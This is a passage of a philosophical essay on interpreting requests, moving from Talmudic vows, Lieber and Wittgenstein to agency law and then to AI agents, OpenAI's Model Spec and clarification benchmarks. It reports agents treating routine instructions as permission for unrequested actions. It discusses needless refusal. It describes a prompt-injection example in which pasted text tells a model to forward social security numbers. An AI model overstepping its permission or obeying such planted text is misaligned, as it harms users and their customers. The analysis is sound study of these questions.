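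Rav's ruling rejects this possibility, but Grandy's principle of humanity would give it more weight, because the man's false belief would be easy to explain. Rabbi Meir credits him with more knowledge, and as a result the man has to pay. Asking him what he meant might not help at this stage, because he has a motive to say that he made a mistake.

Even if we presume that people mean something by their vows, they don't always have to pay. When a man vows half the valuation of a pot, Rabbi Meir makes him pay and the Rabbis do not. The Talmud suggests that these Rabbis may have agreed with Rabbi Meir that nobody speaks for nothing. A medieval commentary printed beside the text explains that the man could still be excused because half a pot is worth nothing, so people don't normally donate one.

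### Fetch some soup meat

The German-American jurist Francis Lieber thought that even the simplest order needs interpretation. Lieber (1839), in *Hermeneutics*, imagines a housekeeper who hands a servant some money and says, "fetch some soupmeat". The servant understands at once that he should:

1. go now, or as soon as his other work allows;
2. spend the money on the meat, and not treat it as a present;
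3. buy the kind of meat that this household normally uses for soup;
4. get the best he can for a fair price;
5. go to the family's usual butcher or to a convenient stall;
6. bring back the change;
7. add nothing nasty or harmful to the meat;
8. fetch it for the family and not for himself.

The housekeeper could have said all this, but then she would have had to explain what counts as a fair price or a convenient stall, and those explanations would have needed explaining too. Lieber mentions nursery stories about a pedant so anxious to be absolutely clear that he never manages to ask for food, and starves.

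His editor adds a real example from 1838, when a boiler explosion killed a fireman on a Thames steamer. The coroner's jury recorded that about ten gallons of boiling water and half a bushel of hot cinders had come out of the boiler, and repeated "then and there" throughout. The court still found the record defective because it gave the day the man was aboard but not the day of the explosion, and because the judges thought "instantly died" might mean that he died the next day.

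Lieber concluded that at some point we have to trust to "common sense and good faith". The servant needs common sense to know which cut to buy. He already knows whose money the change is, but he needs good faith to return it. Only the third item in Lieber's list is about what "soup meat" means, and most of the others are about what the servant may or should do while getting it.

Even the third item depends on knowing the household. A servant who started yesterday may know what soup meat is and still buy a cut the family never eats. Local custom can even change what a number means. Lieber's editor cites a lease case in which a "thousand" rabbits meant 1,200. A new servant therefore has less reason to trust his first reading than a long-serving one does, although both know the same English words.

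### A game the speaker never thought about

The servant can at least suppose that the housekeeper had a particular kind of meat in mind. Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, gives an example where the speaker may have had nothing so definite in mind. Someone says, "Shew the children a game." The listener teaches them to gamble with dice, and the speaker objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice and excluded them when giving the order.

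A parent who leaves her children with a friend and asks him to teach them a game surely doesn't run through a list of unsuitable games, but it can still be true that she didn't mean dice. So the friend can't work out what she meant just from what she was thinking at the time. He has to consider what she would have said if the question had come up, and that depends on what she wants for her children.

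He also understood the word "game". Gambling with dice is a game, so if he says "I showed them a game," he is telling the truth. A parent who had asked for help with a lesson on probability might have been pleased. His mistake was choosing this game, given what he knew about her and the children.

He may also have chosen badly because he likes dice and can't imagine anyone objecting. Interpreters who rely on their own idea of what is sensible can misread statements in the same way, but here the parent can object to more than being misread, because her children have learned to gamble.

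### Charity without truth

"Fetch some soup meat" is neither true nor false, so Wilson's rule, which counts how many of a speaker's statements come out true, doesn't apply to it. In 1957 the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between orders and statements with a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down everything he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his list, he has made a mistake in shopping, but if the detective writes down butter, the mistake is in the record.

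A charitable interpreter of a request therefore has to presume instead that the requester has a sensible aim and that doing what she asks would serve it. This presumption has some support from experience, since people seldom ask for things that are no use to them. It can fail if she is joking or has misunderstood her own situation.

Truth still matters indirectly, because requests depend on beliefs. The housekeeper believes the family will eat at home. If the servant learns on the way to the butcher that they are all eating out, he understands her order as well as before, but he has a reason to speak to her before carrying it out.

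Wittgenstein remarks that the "point" of an order, like the purpose of an object, isn't always clear. A lamp's essential purpose is usually to give light, not to fill an empty corner. Suppose a woman calls from upstairs, "Bring me the lamp from the hall." If she wants to read, a good torch would do. If she wants to photograph the lamp and sell it, a torch is useless. Bringing the lamp meets her request either way, so the person she asks needs to know why she wants it only if he can't find it or thinks he has a better idea.

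This is a reason to be careful when guessing at someone's aim. A guess helps when her words leave several possibilities open, but it is riskier when the interpreter uses it to replace what she asked for with something else.

### Understanding a request and having permission

Someone who misinterprets a statement has a false belief, which he can give up when he learns better. If he acts on a misinterpreted request, he also changes something, and correcting his belief doesn't undo that change. For example, a servant who misunderstood a shopping order can't return the meat once the cook has boiled it.

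Carrying out a request also takes permission, which the request itself often supplies. When the housekeeper hands over her money, she allows the servant to spend it on meat, but not on whatever he likes. He could understand her perfectly and still exceed what she allowed.

American law has a rule about this for agents, people who act on behalf of somebody else, in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of agency law. According to Open Casebook, agents may do what the other person's words or conduct call for, and whatever is necessary or incidental to her objectives, as the agents reasonably understand them. One question in the textbook is whether an instruction to fix the brakes would allow someone to order parts, or to open a laboratory and develop new braking technology. Ordering parts seems to fall within the instruction, since he may be unable to fix the brakes without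 them. Opening a laboratory doesn't, even if it would eventually produce better brakes.

In another example from Open Casebook, the owner of a bike shop asks an assistant for a cup of coffee. The assistant charges a $12,000 Italian espresso machine to the owner's account, so that the owner will always have good coffee. The assistant is right that the owner wants good coffee, but no reasonable person would take a request for one cup as permission to spend $12,000. The more generously an assistant describes the owner's aims, the more purchases will seem to serve them, so it can't determine where permission ends through charity about aims alone.

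A person can make a clear request without having the authority to permit what it asks for. The Talmud discusses a man who tries to dedicate another person's animal to the Temple. He can't make it sacred, because it isn't his. Rav holds that he owes the animal's market value, on the assumption that he knew this and meant to promise money. Rav Ashi limits the ruling to a man who says that the gift is incumbent on him. If he says, "This animal is consecrated," he owes nothing, because he was clearly trying to dedicate the animal itself.

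The same goes for a bank clerk who receives a stranger's request to empty your account. Even if the request is unambiguous and the stranger's aim makes sense, the clerk should not carry it out.

### Delete the old drafts

Suppose Priya tells her assistant Tom, "Delete the old drafts." All the drafts are hers, and he has her permission to delete whichever ones she means. He sees two readings. On the broad one, she means every old draft in the folder, and on the narrow one, she means only the drafts of the report they finished this morning. From what he knows of her, he thinks the broad reading has a 90% chance of being right and the narrow one 10%.

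If he deletes everything when she meant only this morning's report, he destroys work she needs, a loss of 100. If he deletes too little, she has to send him back to finish the job, a loss of 2. Asking her counts as a loss of 1, and we assume she answers clearly. The last column of the table shows what happens if Priya can restore wrongly deleted files at a loss of 1.

| What Tom does | Expected cost if deletion is permanent | Expected cost if she can undo it for 1 |
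|---|---|---|
| Deletes every old draft | 0.1 × 100 = 10 | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 |
| Deletes only this report's drafts | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Asks first | 1 | 1 |

If deletion is permanent, Tom should ask, even though he is 90% sure what Priya means. If he can't ask, he should follow the narrow reading, even though it is probably wrong. The most likely reading is the worst one to act on because a mistake, though rare, would do so much harm. Tom can still believe that Priya probably meant all the drafts, just as Steve's neighbour could keep her dog indoors without deciding that Steve was malicious.

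To work out how sure Tom would have to be to delete without asking, let p be the probability of the broad reading. Deleting everything has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p), which is less than the loss from asking only if p is above 0.99. Deleting only this report's drafts has an expected loss of 2p, which is less than the loss from asking only if p is below 0.5. So if deletion is permanent, he should ask whenever he thinks the broad reading is between 50% and 99% likely.

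He might become more than 99% confident without disturbing her. If her notes show that she clears the whole folder after every report, he has good evidence for the broad reading. The fact that she could sensibly want a tidy folder is much weaker evidence, because she could just as sensibly want to keep last year's drafts.

When Priya can restore the files, deleting everything becomes the best choice by a wide margin. But this depends on the backup working and on her noticing the mistake in time. If there is a chance q that she can't recover the files, the expected cost of deleting everything is

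0.1 × (100q + 1 × (1 − q)).

This exceeds 1, the loss from asking, when q is above 1/11, or about 9%. Tom should therefore check that the backup exists before relying on it.

He could also make the action reversible by moving the drafts to another folder for a month. This would suit Priya if she only wants to tidy up. But if the drafts contain a client's medical records and she has promised to destroy them, keeping a copy is what she wanted to avoid. He therefore needs some idea of her aim before he can tell which mistakes are reversible.

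### When to act without asking

Waiting for an answer is often more harmful than it is in this example. Suppose Priya is on a long flight, and the full folder is stopping her colleagues from saving their work. If the loss from waiting were 20 instead of 1, Tom shouldn't wait. If deletion is permanent, he should delete only this report's drafts, at an expected loss of 1.8, and tell her what he has left in place. Delay is a good reason to act without an answer, but in this case it isn't a reason to act on the most likely reading.

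In an emergency, even that much thought may take too long. When someone up a ladder shouts "Turn off the power!", a helper who asks whether she means the whole house or just the kitchen could get her killed. He should switch off everything, because she can easily reset the clocks later.

Requesters can also reasonably want not to be asked questions. People hand over a task partly to stop thinking about it, and the housekeeper would have little use for a servant who came back to check all eight of Lieber's points. Suppose he is 99% sure of each point, and that each mistake would mean a loss of 5 for her and each question a loss of 1. Acting on his own judgement then has an expected loss of 8 × 0.01 × 5, or 0.4, while asking all eight questions has a loss of 8.

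Questions may also become less useful as Tom asks more of them. If he asks Priya about every file, she may start answering yes without reading, and then he has interrupted her without learning what she wants. Asking can also protect him more than it helps her, since an assistant is rarely blamed for doing what was approved.

Some requests leave room for choice on purpose. Wittgenstein's example is "Stand roughly there", which a person might say in a city square while pointing. Someone who asked for the exact spot would have misunderstood the request, because there isn't one. Similarly, the parent who wants the children to learn a game may be happy with any of a hundred games. Her friend should ask about dice if he is in doubt, but he needn't ask her to choose between snap and hide-and-seek.

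However, even if Priya hates interruptions, she may prefer one question to losing a year's work. If she says, "Just use your judgement," she accepts some risk to her own drafts, and Tom can reasonably ask her fewer questions. But she can't accept that risk for a colleague who keeps files in the same folder, so Tom should ask the colleague before deleting those files.

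## AI systems that act on requests

Tom knew Priya's habits and could ask her which drafts she meant. People now give similar instructions to AI agents, programs built on language models that can read files, run code and send messages with little supervision. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example from an online checkout. Payments keep timing out, so the user tells an agent, "Add a retry module to pay again".

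Let us call this user Mina and suppose that she owns the shop. She is honest and her words are clear, but the agent has to settle several things before it can act:

1. which part of the code takes payments;
2. how long to wait before trying again, and how often to try;
3. whether "pay again" means charging the card again or making sure that the order gets paid;
4. what to do if the first attempt went through after all;
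5. whether it may test the module on real cards;
6. whether it may change the live shop or should leave the new code for her to check.

The agent can settle the first two by reading the code and following common practice. The third and fourth matter much more. In the example, the shop's records show that a timed-out payment has usually gone through and only the confirmation got lost. If this is true of 90 of every 100 timed-out payments, an agent that retries all 100 will charge 90 customers twice.

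Asking Mina wouldn't prevent this, because she thinks the payments are failing. One question was enough for Priya because she knew which drafts she meant. Mina knows what she wants, but how to get it depends on a fact she doesn't know, which the agent can find in the records.

The last two items are about permission. While reading the records, the agent may also find customers who retried on their own and paid twice. Mina would probably want them refunded, but she hasn't asked the agent to refund anyone.

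### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The rules below are from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, but mention no change to the rules about users' intentions or agents' autonomy.

OpenAI wants its models to consider "not just the literal wording of instructions, but also the underlying intent". They should also consider what other people affected by a request, such as Mina's customers, would plausibly want.

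Under the heading "Assume best intentions", OpenAI says that models handling ambiguous requests should presume that users have goals like those of "an average, reasonable human being", that they mean well, and that they have at least a weak preference for things like kindness and truth. Someone who types "legal insider trading" should therefore get an explanation of when company insiders may lawfully trade their own firm's shares, without a lecture about crime. The first presumption resembles Grandy's principle of humanity, except that Grandy's interpreter compares speakers with herself. An average person is the safer standard for a language model because nobody knows how closely the model's own pattern of responses matches its users' thinking.

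OpenAI is stricter about acting on aims that users haven't stated. A model may suggest how to handle a difficult colleague, but it must not message the colleague on its own initiative. For longer tasks, the user and the model should agree on which subgoals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask. The model must stay within those limits even if exceeding them seems to be in the user's interest. This would rule out the $12,000 espresso machine. Agents don't always stay within such limits. ABC News reported in October 2026 that some of OpenAI's agents had, according to the company, taken routine instructions as permission for something nobody had asked for.

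When a request is unclear, the model should first look for the answer in the available files or other trusted sources. If it is still unsure, it should weigh "the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user", much as Tom did with the drafts. OpenAI's examples show how this works:

| Request | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Help write a Valentine's card to a husband | Ask what sort of card the user has in mind |
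| Name popular colleges in Rochester | Assume Rochester, New York, and mention the assumption |
| Book a business trip to London | Confirm the dates, budget and other details before booking |
| Unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails | Offer to show the list first, and to archive the emails instead of deleting them |

The request about emails is hardly ambiguous, since the user says "deleting". OpenAI still wants a check because the model might pick the wrong emails and the user might not be able to recover them. This goes further than charity, which helps choose between readings. Even a model that is sure what a request means can make mistakes carrying it out.

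Another example shows that an interpreter has to know which words are the speaker's before presuming that the speaker is sensible. A user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for a summary to send to colleagues. The pasted text ends with an instruction to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. If the model presumed that the user meant every word, it would help a thief. It is much more plausible that the user copied the instruction without noticing it, so OpenAI wants the model to point it out and do nothing until the user confirms.

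OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow these rules. It has published tests of how well they comply, but these tests cover text conversations and not agents at work, which the company tests internally.

### Do agents notice what is missing?

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 500 real reports of software problems. Another model summarized each report, leaving out details such as code and error messages. The six models then tried to fix the software using the full report, the summary alone, or the summary plus answers from a simulated user who had the full report.

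The third condition of the first experiment required the agents to ask questions. Every model solved more problems than it did with the summary alone, by up to 74%. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of its success rate with full reports, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own.

The second experiment tested whether the agents could tell when they needed to ask. Each agent received either a summary or a full report and could decide for itself whether to ask. The mildest instruction said only that it could ask if anything was unclear, and the strongest said that asking was critical to success. The table shows two kinds of mistake for four of the models.

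| Model | Instruction | Didn't ask about a summary | Asked about a full report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | mild | 44% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | strong | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | mild | 81% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | strong | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | mild | 57% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | strong | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | either | 100% | 0% |

The strong instruction made Llama ask about nearly everything, so it wasn't detecting gaps. Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, whatever the instruction. When the researchers didn't mention questions, the models almost never asked any. The figures may slightly exaggerate the failures, because the researchers counted only questions asked in an agent's first three turns.

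These models date from 2024 and 2025, and developers have since worked on the problem. *Learning Value-Guided Clarification for Interactive Agents*, or *CLEAT* (2026), presents an agent trained to decide when a question is worthwhile. The agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of all cases. The tasks were different, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but they suggest that training strongly affects whether an agent asks or guesses.

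Asking matters even more when an agent builds something new. According to *ICAE-Bench* (2026), requirements missing at the start of a software project can affect its whole architecture, whereas in an existing program they usually affect only one part. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on real commissions from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An agent first questioned a simulated client and then had to build the software without further help. For two models, the researchers also measured success without any questions and with the complete requirements:

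| Share of jobs that passed every test | No contact with the client | After asking questions | Complete requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking closed 62% of the gap for the first model and 52% for the second. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models in the study, completed 67% of the jobs after asking. But the agents had instructions to clarify the details, so the study doesn't show how often they would have asked without being told to. The simulated client also knew all the requirements, and another program checked its answers for accuracy, so real clients would probably be less helpful.

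Agents sometimes misunderstood the client's answers. When the researchers later quizzed them on requirements that the client had fully explained, the agents got between 2.8% and 6.4% of the questions wrong, depending on the model.

Liu and colleagues studied users like Mina, who don't know everything the job requires. Each of their 64 tasks had five requirements. The user's first instruction never covered more than two of them, and in 39% of the tasks it covered none. The agents could work out the rest from the project's files or by running experiments. If an agent failed, the simulated user described what had gone wrong, such as a double charge, and the agent could try again, up to a total of four attempts.

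Success rates for eight leading models were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with a complete one, and the users' complaints didn't close the gap. Many agents fixed the case the user complained about but missed the rule behind it. Others never opened the record that showed what to do. In the shop, the first kind of agent would deal with the one order Mina mentioned and leave the module charging other people twice.

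### Does an agent need charity to understand a request?

Davidson argued that we can't understand speakers without presuming that they are largely coherent and right. His argument seems to apply to any interpreter, however fast it works and however many people it serves. An AI agent couldn't make sense of Mina's request without presuming that she has customers, wants them to pay for their orders, and thinks a second attempt would help.

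The argument allows the agent to think Mina is wrong about why the payments time out. She sees only error messages, so she naturally believes that the payments failed, and on Grandy's approach the agent can attribute this mistake to her without thinking her foolish. This works better than requiring the agent to find her right, since the agent would then have to suppose that she knows the payments went through and wants to charge people again.

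Davidson's interpreter also stands in the same rain as Kurt, whereas Mina and her agent share little context. The agent reads records that she has never opened, and she hears from customers whom it never meets. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation". So when the records conflict with what Mina seems to believe, the agent should tell her what it found. She may know something that explains the conflict, such as a fault in last week's records.

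As with the servant's shopping, understanding a request is different from having permission to act on it, so Davidson's argument doesn't show that the agent may send refunds, or even install the module.

### Are sensible readings usually right?

An agent might instead rely on experience, since people usually want what a sensible person in their position would want. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may be good at guessing what that is. Liu and colleagues looked at 100 records of people working with coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something the work turned out to need. The agents could have used the project itself to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. Agents therefore have good reason to investigate and make informed guesses, but nearly half of those additions had to come from the user.

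An agent's speed makes a wrong guess harder to stop. If Tom deleted files one at a time, he might notice last year's accounts among them, but an agent can empty the folder before anyone looks. But an agent can also read a year of payment records in the time Tom would need to find them, so it has less excuse for guessing when the evidence is available.

When many people use the same model, one mistake can affect all of them. Suppose that 1,000 shop owners each hire a different programmer to write a retry module, and each programmer independently has a 5% chance of writing one that charges people twice. About 50 shops will have the fault, and the number will almost certainly be between 25 and 75. Now suppose that all 1,000 owners use the same model, which has a 5% chance of always making this mistake and a 95% chance of never making it. Most likely no shop will have the fault, but otherwise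 they all will.

The expected number of faulty shops is 50 in both cases. But if every shop charged people twice on the same day, banks and customer services might not cope. One advantage of a shared fault is that the developer can correct it for everyone once somebody reports it.

A model rewarded in training for finishing tasks may come to favour readings of a request that let it carry on. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspect that training explains why Qwen 3 Coder never asked, but they don't show that this kind of reward was the cause. OpenAI similarly warns that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations.

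This gives us an undercutting defeater for an agent's confidence. If an agent's training would have made it equally sure of an unclear request, we learn very little when it reports that it is 99% sure what Mina means, and Tom's rule of deleting everything only when the agent is more than 99% sure would not protect her. The developers would have to check how often the agent is right when it reports 99%, using requests whose meaning they know. They would also have to check different kinds of users and tasks separately, because an agent could be right about most shops and regularly wrong about, for example, charities that take monthly donations.

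### Do people deserve a charitable reading from a machine?

Aquinas argued that we injure people by thinking ill of them without sufficient cause. It is unclear whether a language model can think ill of anyone in his sense. But a refusal that implies a person has bad motives can insult them and leave them without help, even if the model has no opinion of them. If people are owed better treatment, it is easiest to assign that duty to the company that trained the model.

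A model usually has less information than Steve's neighbour did. It often has no way to tell who is asking or whether they have lied before, and someone it refuses can try again with a different story. OpenAI therefore looks mainly at what kind of help a person wants. In one of its examples, a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods to watch for. The model should answer, even though thieves could use the same information, but it should refuse to explain how to get away with shoplifting.

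This policy is easier to defend when considering everyone who might send the same request. If 10,000 people say they own shops and ask what shoplifting methods to look out for, and 100 of them are thieves, refusing would turn away 9,900 honest people to withhold fairly common knowledge from the other 100. But if the information would let even one of the 10,000 make a biological weapon, courtesy towards the rest couldn't justify providing it. OpenAI forbids detailed instructions for such weapons no matter who asks, so a refusal doesn't imply suspicion of the person asking.

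The moral argument also justifies less when a model acts than when it answers. Mina may be entitled to have the agent assume she is an honest trader. That doesn't entitle her to a module that double-charges her customers, who haven't agreed to bear the risk of her mistakes. It also doesn't entitle her to have the agent pursue whatever noble aims it could attribute to her. Like Joan, whose letter the councillor improved, she can reasonably want a response to what she said.

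### Whose effort does a default save?

An agent could save effort by not questioning every instruction, just as people save effort by presuming honesty. But the agent can often check the facts easily, while its questions take up the user's time, so it has a reason to presume less and investigate more before it asks anything.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that the Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per task, and Qwen 3 Coder, when required to ask, roughly six. Qwen's extra questions yielded only about 5% more information by the researchers' measure. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about technical details that a user wouldn't know.

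Somebody pays for the computing time spent investigating. Claude Sonnet 4 took more steps when it asked the user questions, an average of 75 compared with 65, but it also solved more of the problems.

Questions also add up for a user who runs many agents. If Mina runs 20 agents and each asks four questions, she has 80 to answer. OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm too many trivial steps could lead them to approve everything automatically. An agent should therefore ask only about choices that matter and that it can't settle itself. It can list its smaller assumptions when it delivers the work, so the user can correct them.

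The best time for an agent to ask questions may be early. Li and colleagues studied when real clients revealed requirements they had left out of their first request, and found that on average 69% of these came up in the first quarter of the conversation. An agent that asks at the start can catch many of them before it builds anything on a wrong guess, although some clients only learn what they want when they see a first version.

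### The harm of literalism and needless refusal

These reasons for caution could produce an agent that does only what the words say, or that refuses whenever it is unsure. Both policies can do a lot of harm. Liu and colleagues told some agents to treat the user's request as the complete specification and others to treat it as evidence of what the user needed. The share of requirements met was 16 to 34 percentage points higher in the second group. In Mina's case, the literal reading is also the dangerous one, because it leads to double charges.

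Refusing a request leaves the person with the problem, even though it can seem safe because the agent hasn't done anything. The person may also have had a good reason to ask. OpenAI tells its models to refuse only when its rules require it. For example, if someone wants a business plan for a tobacco company, the model should write one without first demanding an ethical justification.

Sometimes a model can accept a person's aim and refuse only the means. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should decline to help with the forgery but offer to explain how to appeal or find a patient advocate. A less charitable model might treat the user as a fraudster and end the conversation, and a more literal one might explain how to copy the signature.

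OpenAI's strict limits on autonomy are in some tension with Liu and colleagues' view that agents should meet requirements that users haven't thought of. It helps to ask whether an unstated requirement affects how the agent does the job or adds another job. A retry module works properly only if it avoids charging people twice, so the agent can build in a check for earlier payments without asking. Refunding customers who have already paid twice is a separate job, and Mina should decide whether to do it.

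Some cases fall in between. The agent might discover that the checkout waits only two seconds for a confirmation, and that waiting ten would prevent most timeouts. Changing this setting would serve Mina's aim better than the module she asked for, but it is a different solution, and she may have chosen two seconds for a reason. The agent could build the module, test it with made-up card numbers, and leave the live shop unchanged until she approves the change. It could also tell her about the two-second limit and give her a list of customers who paid twice.
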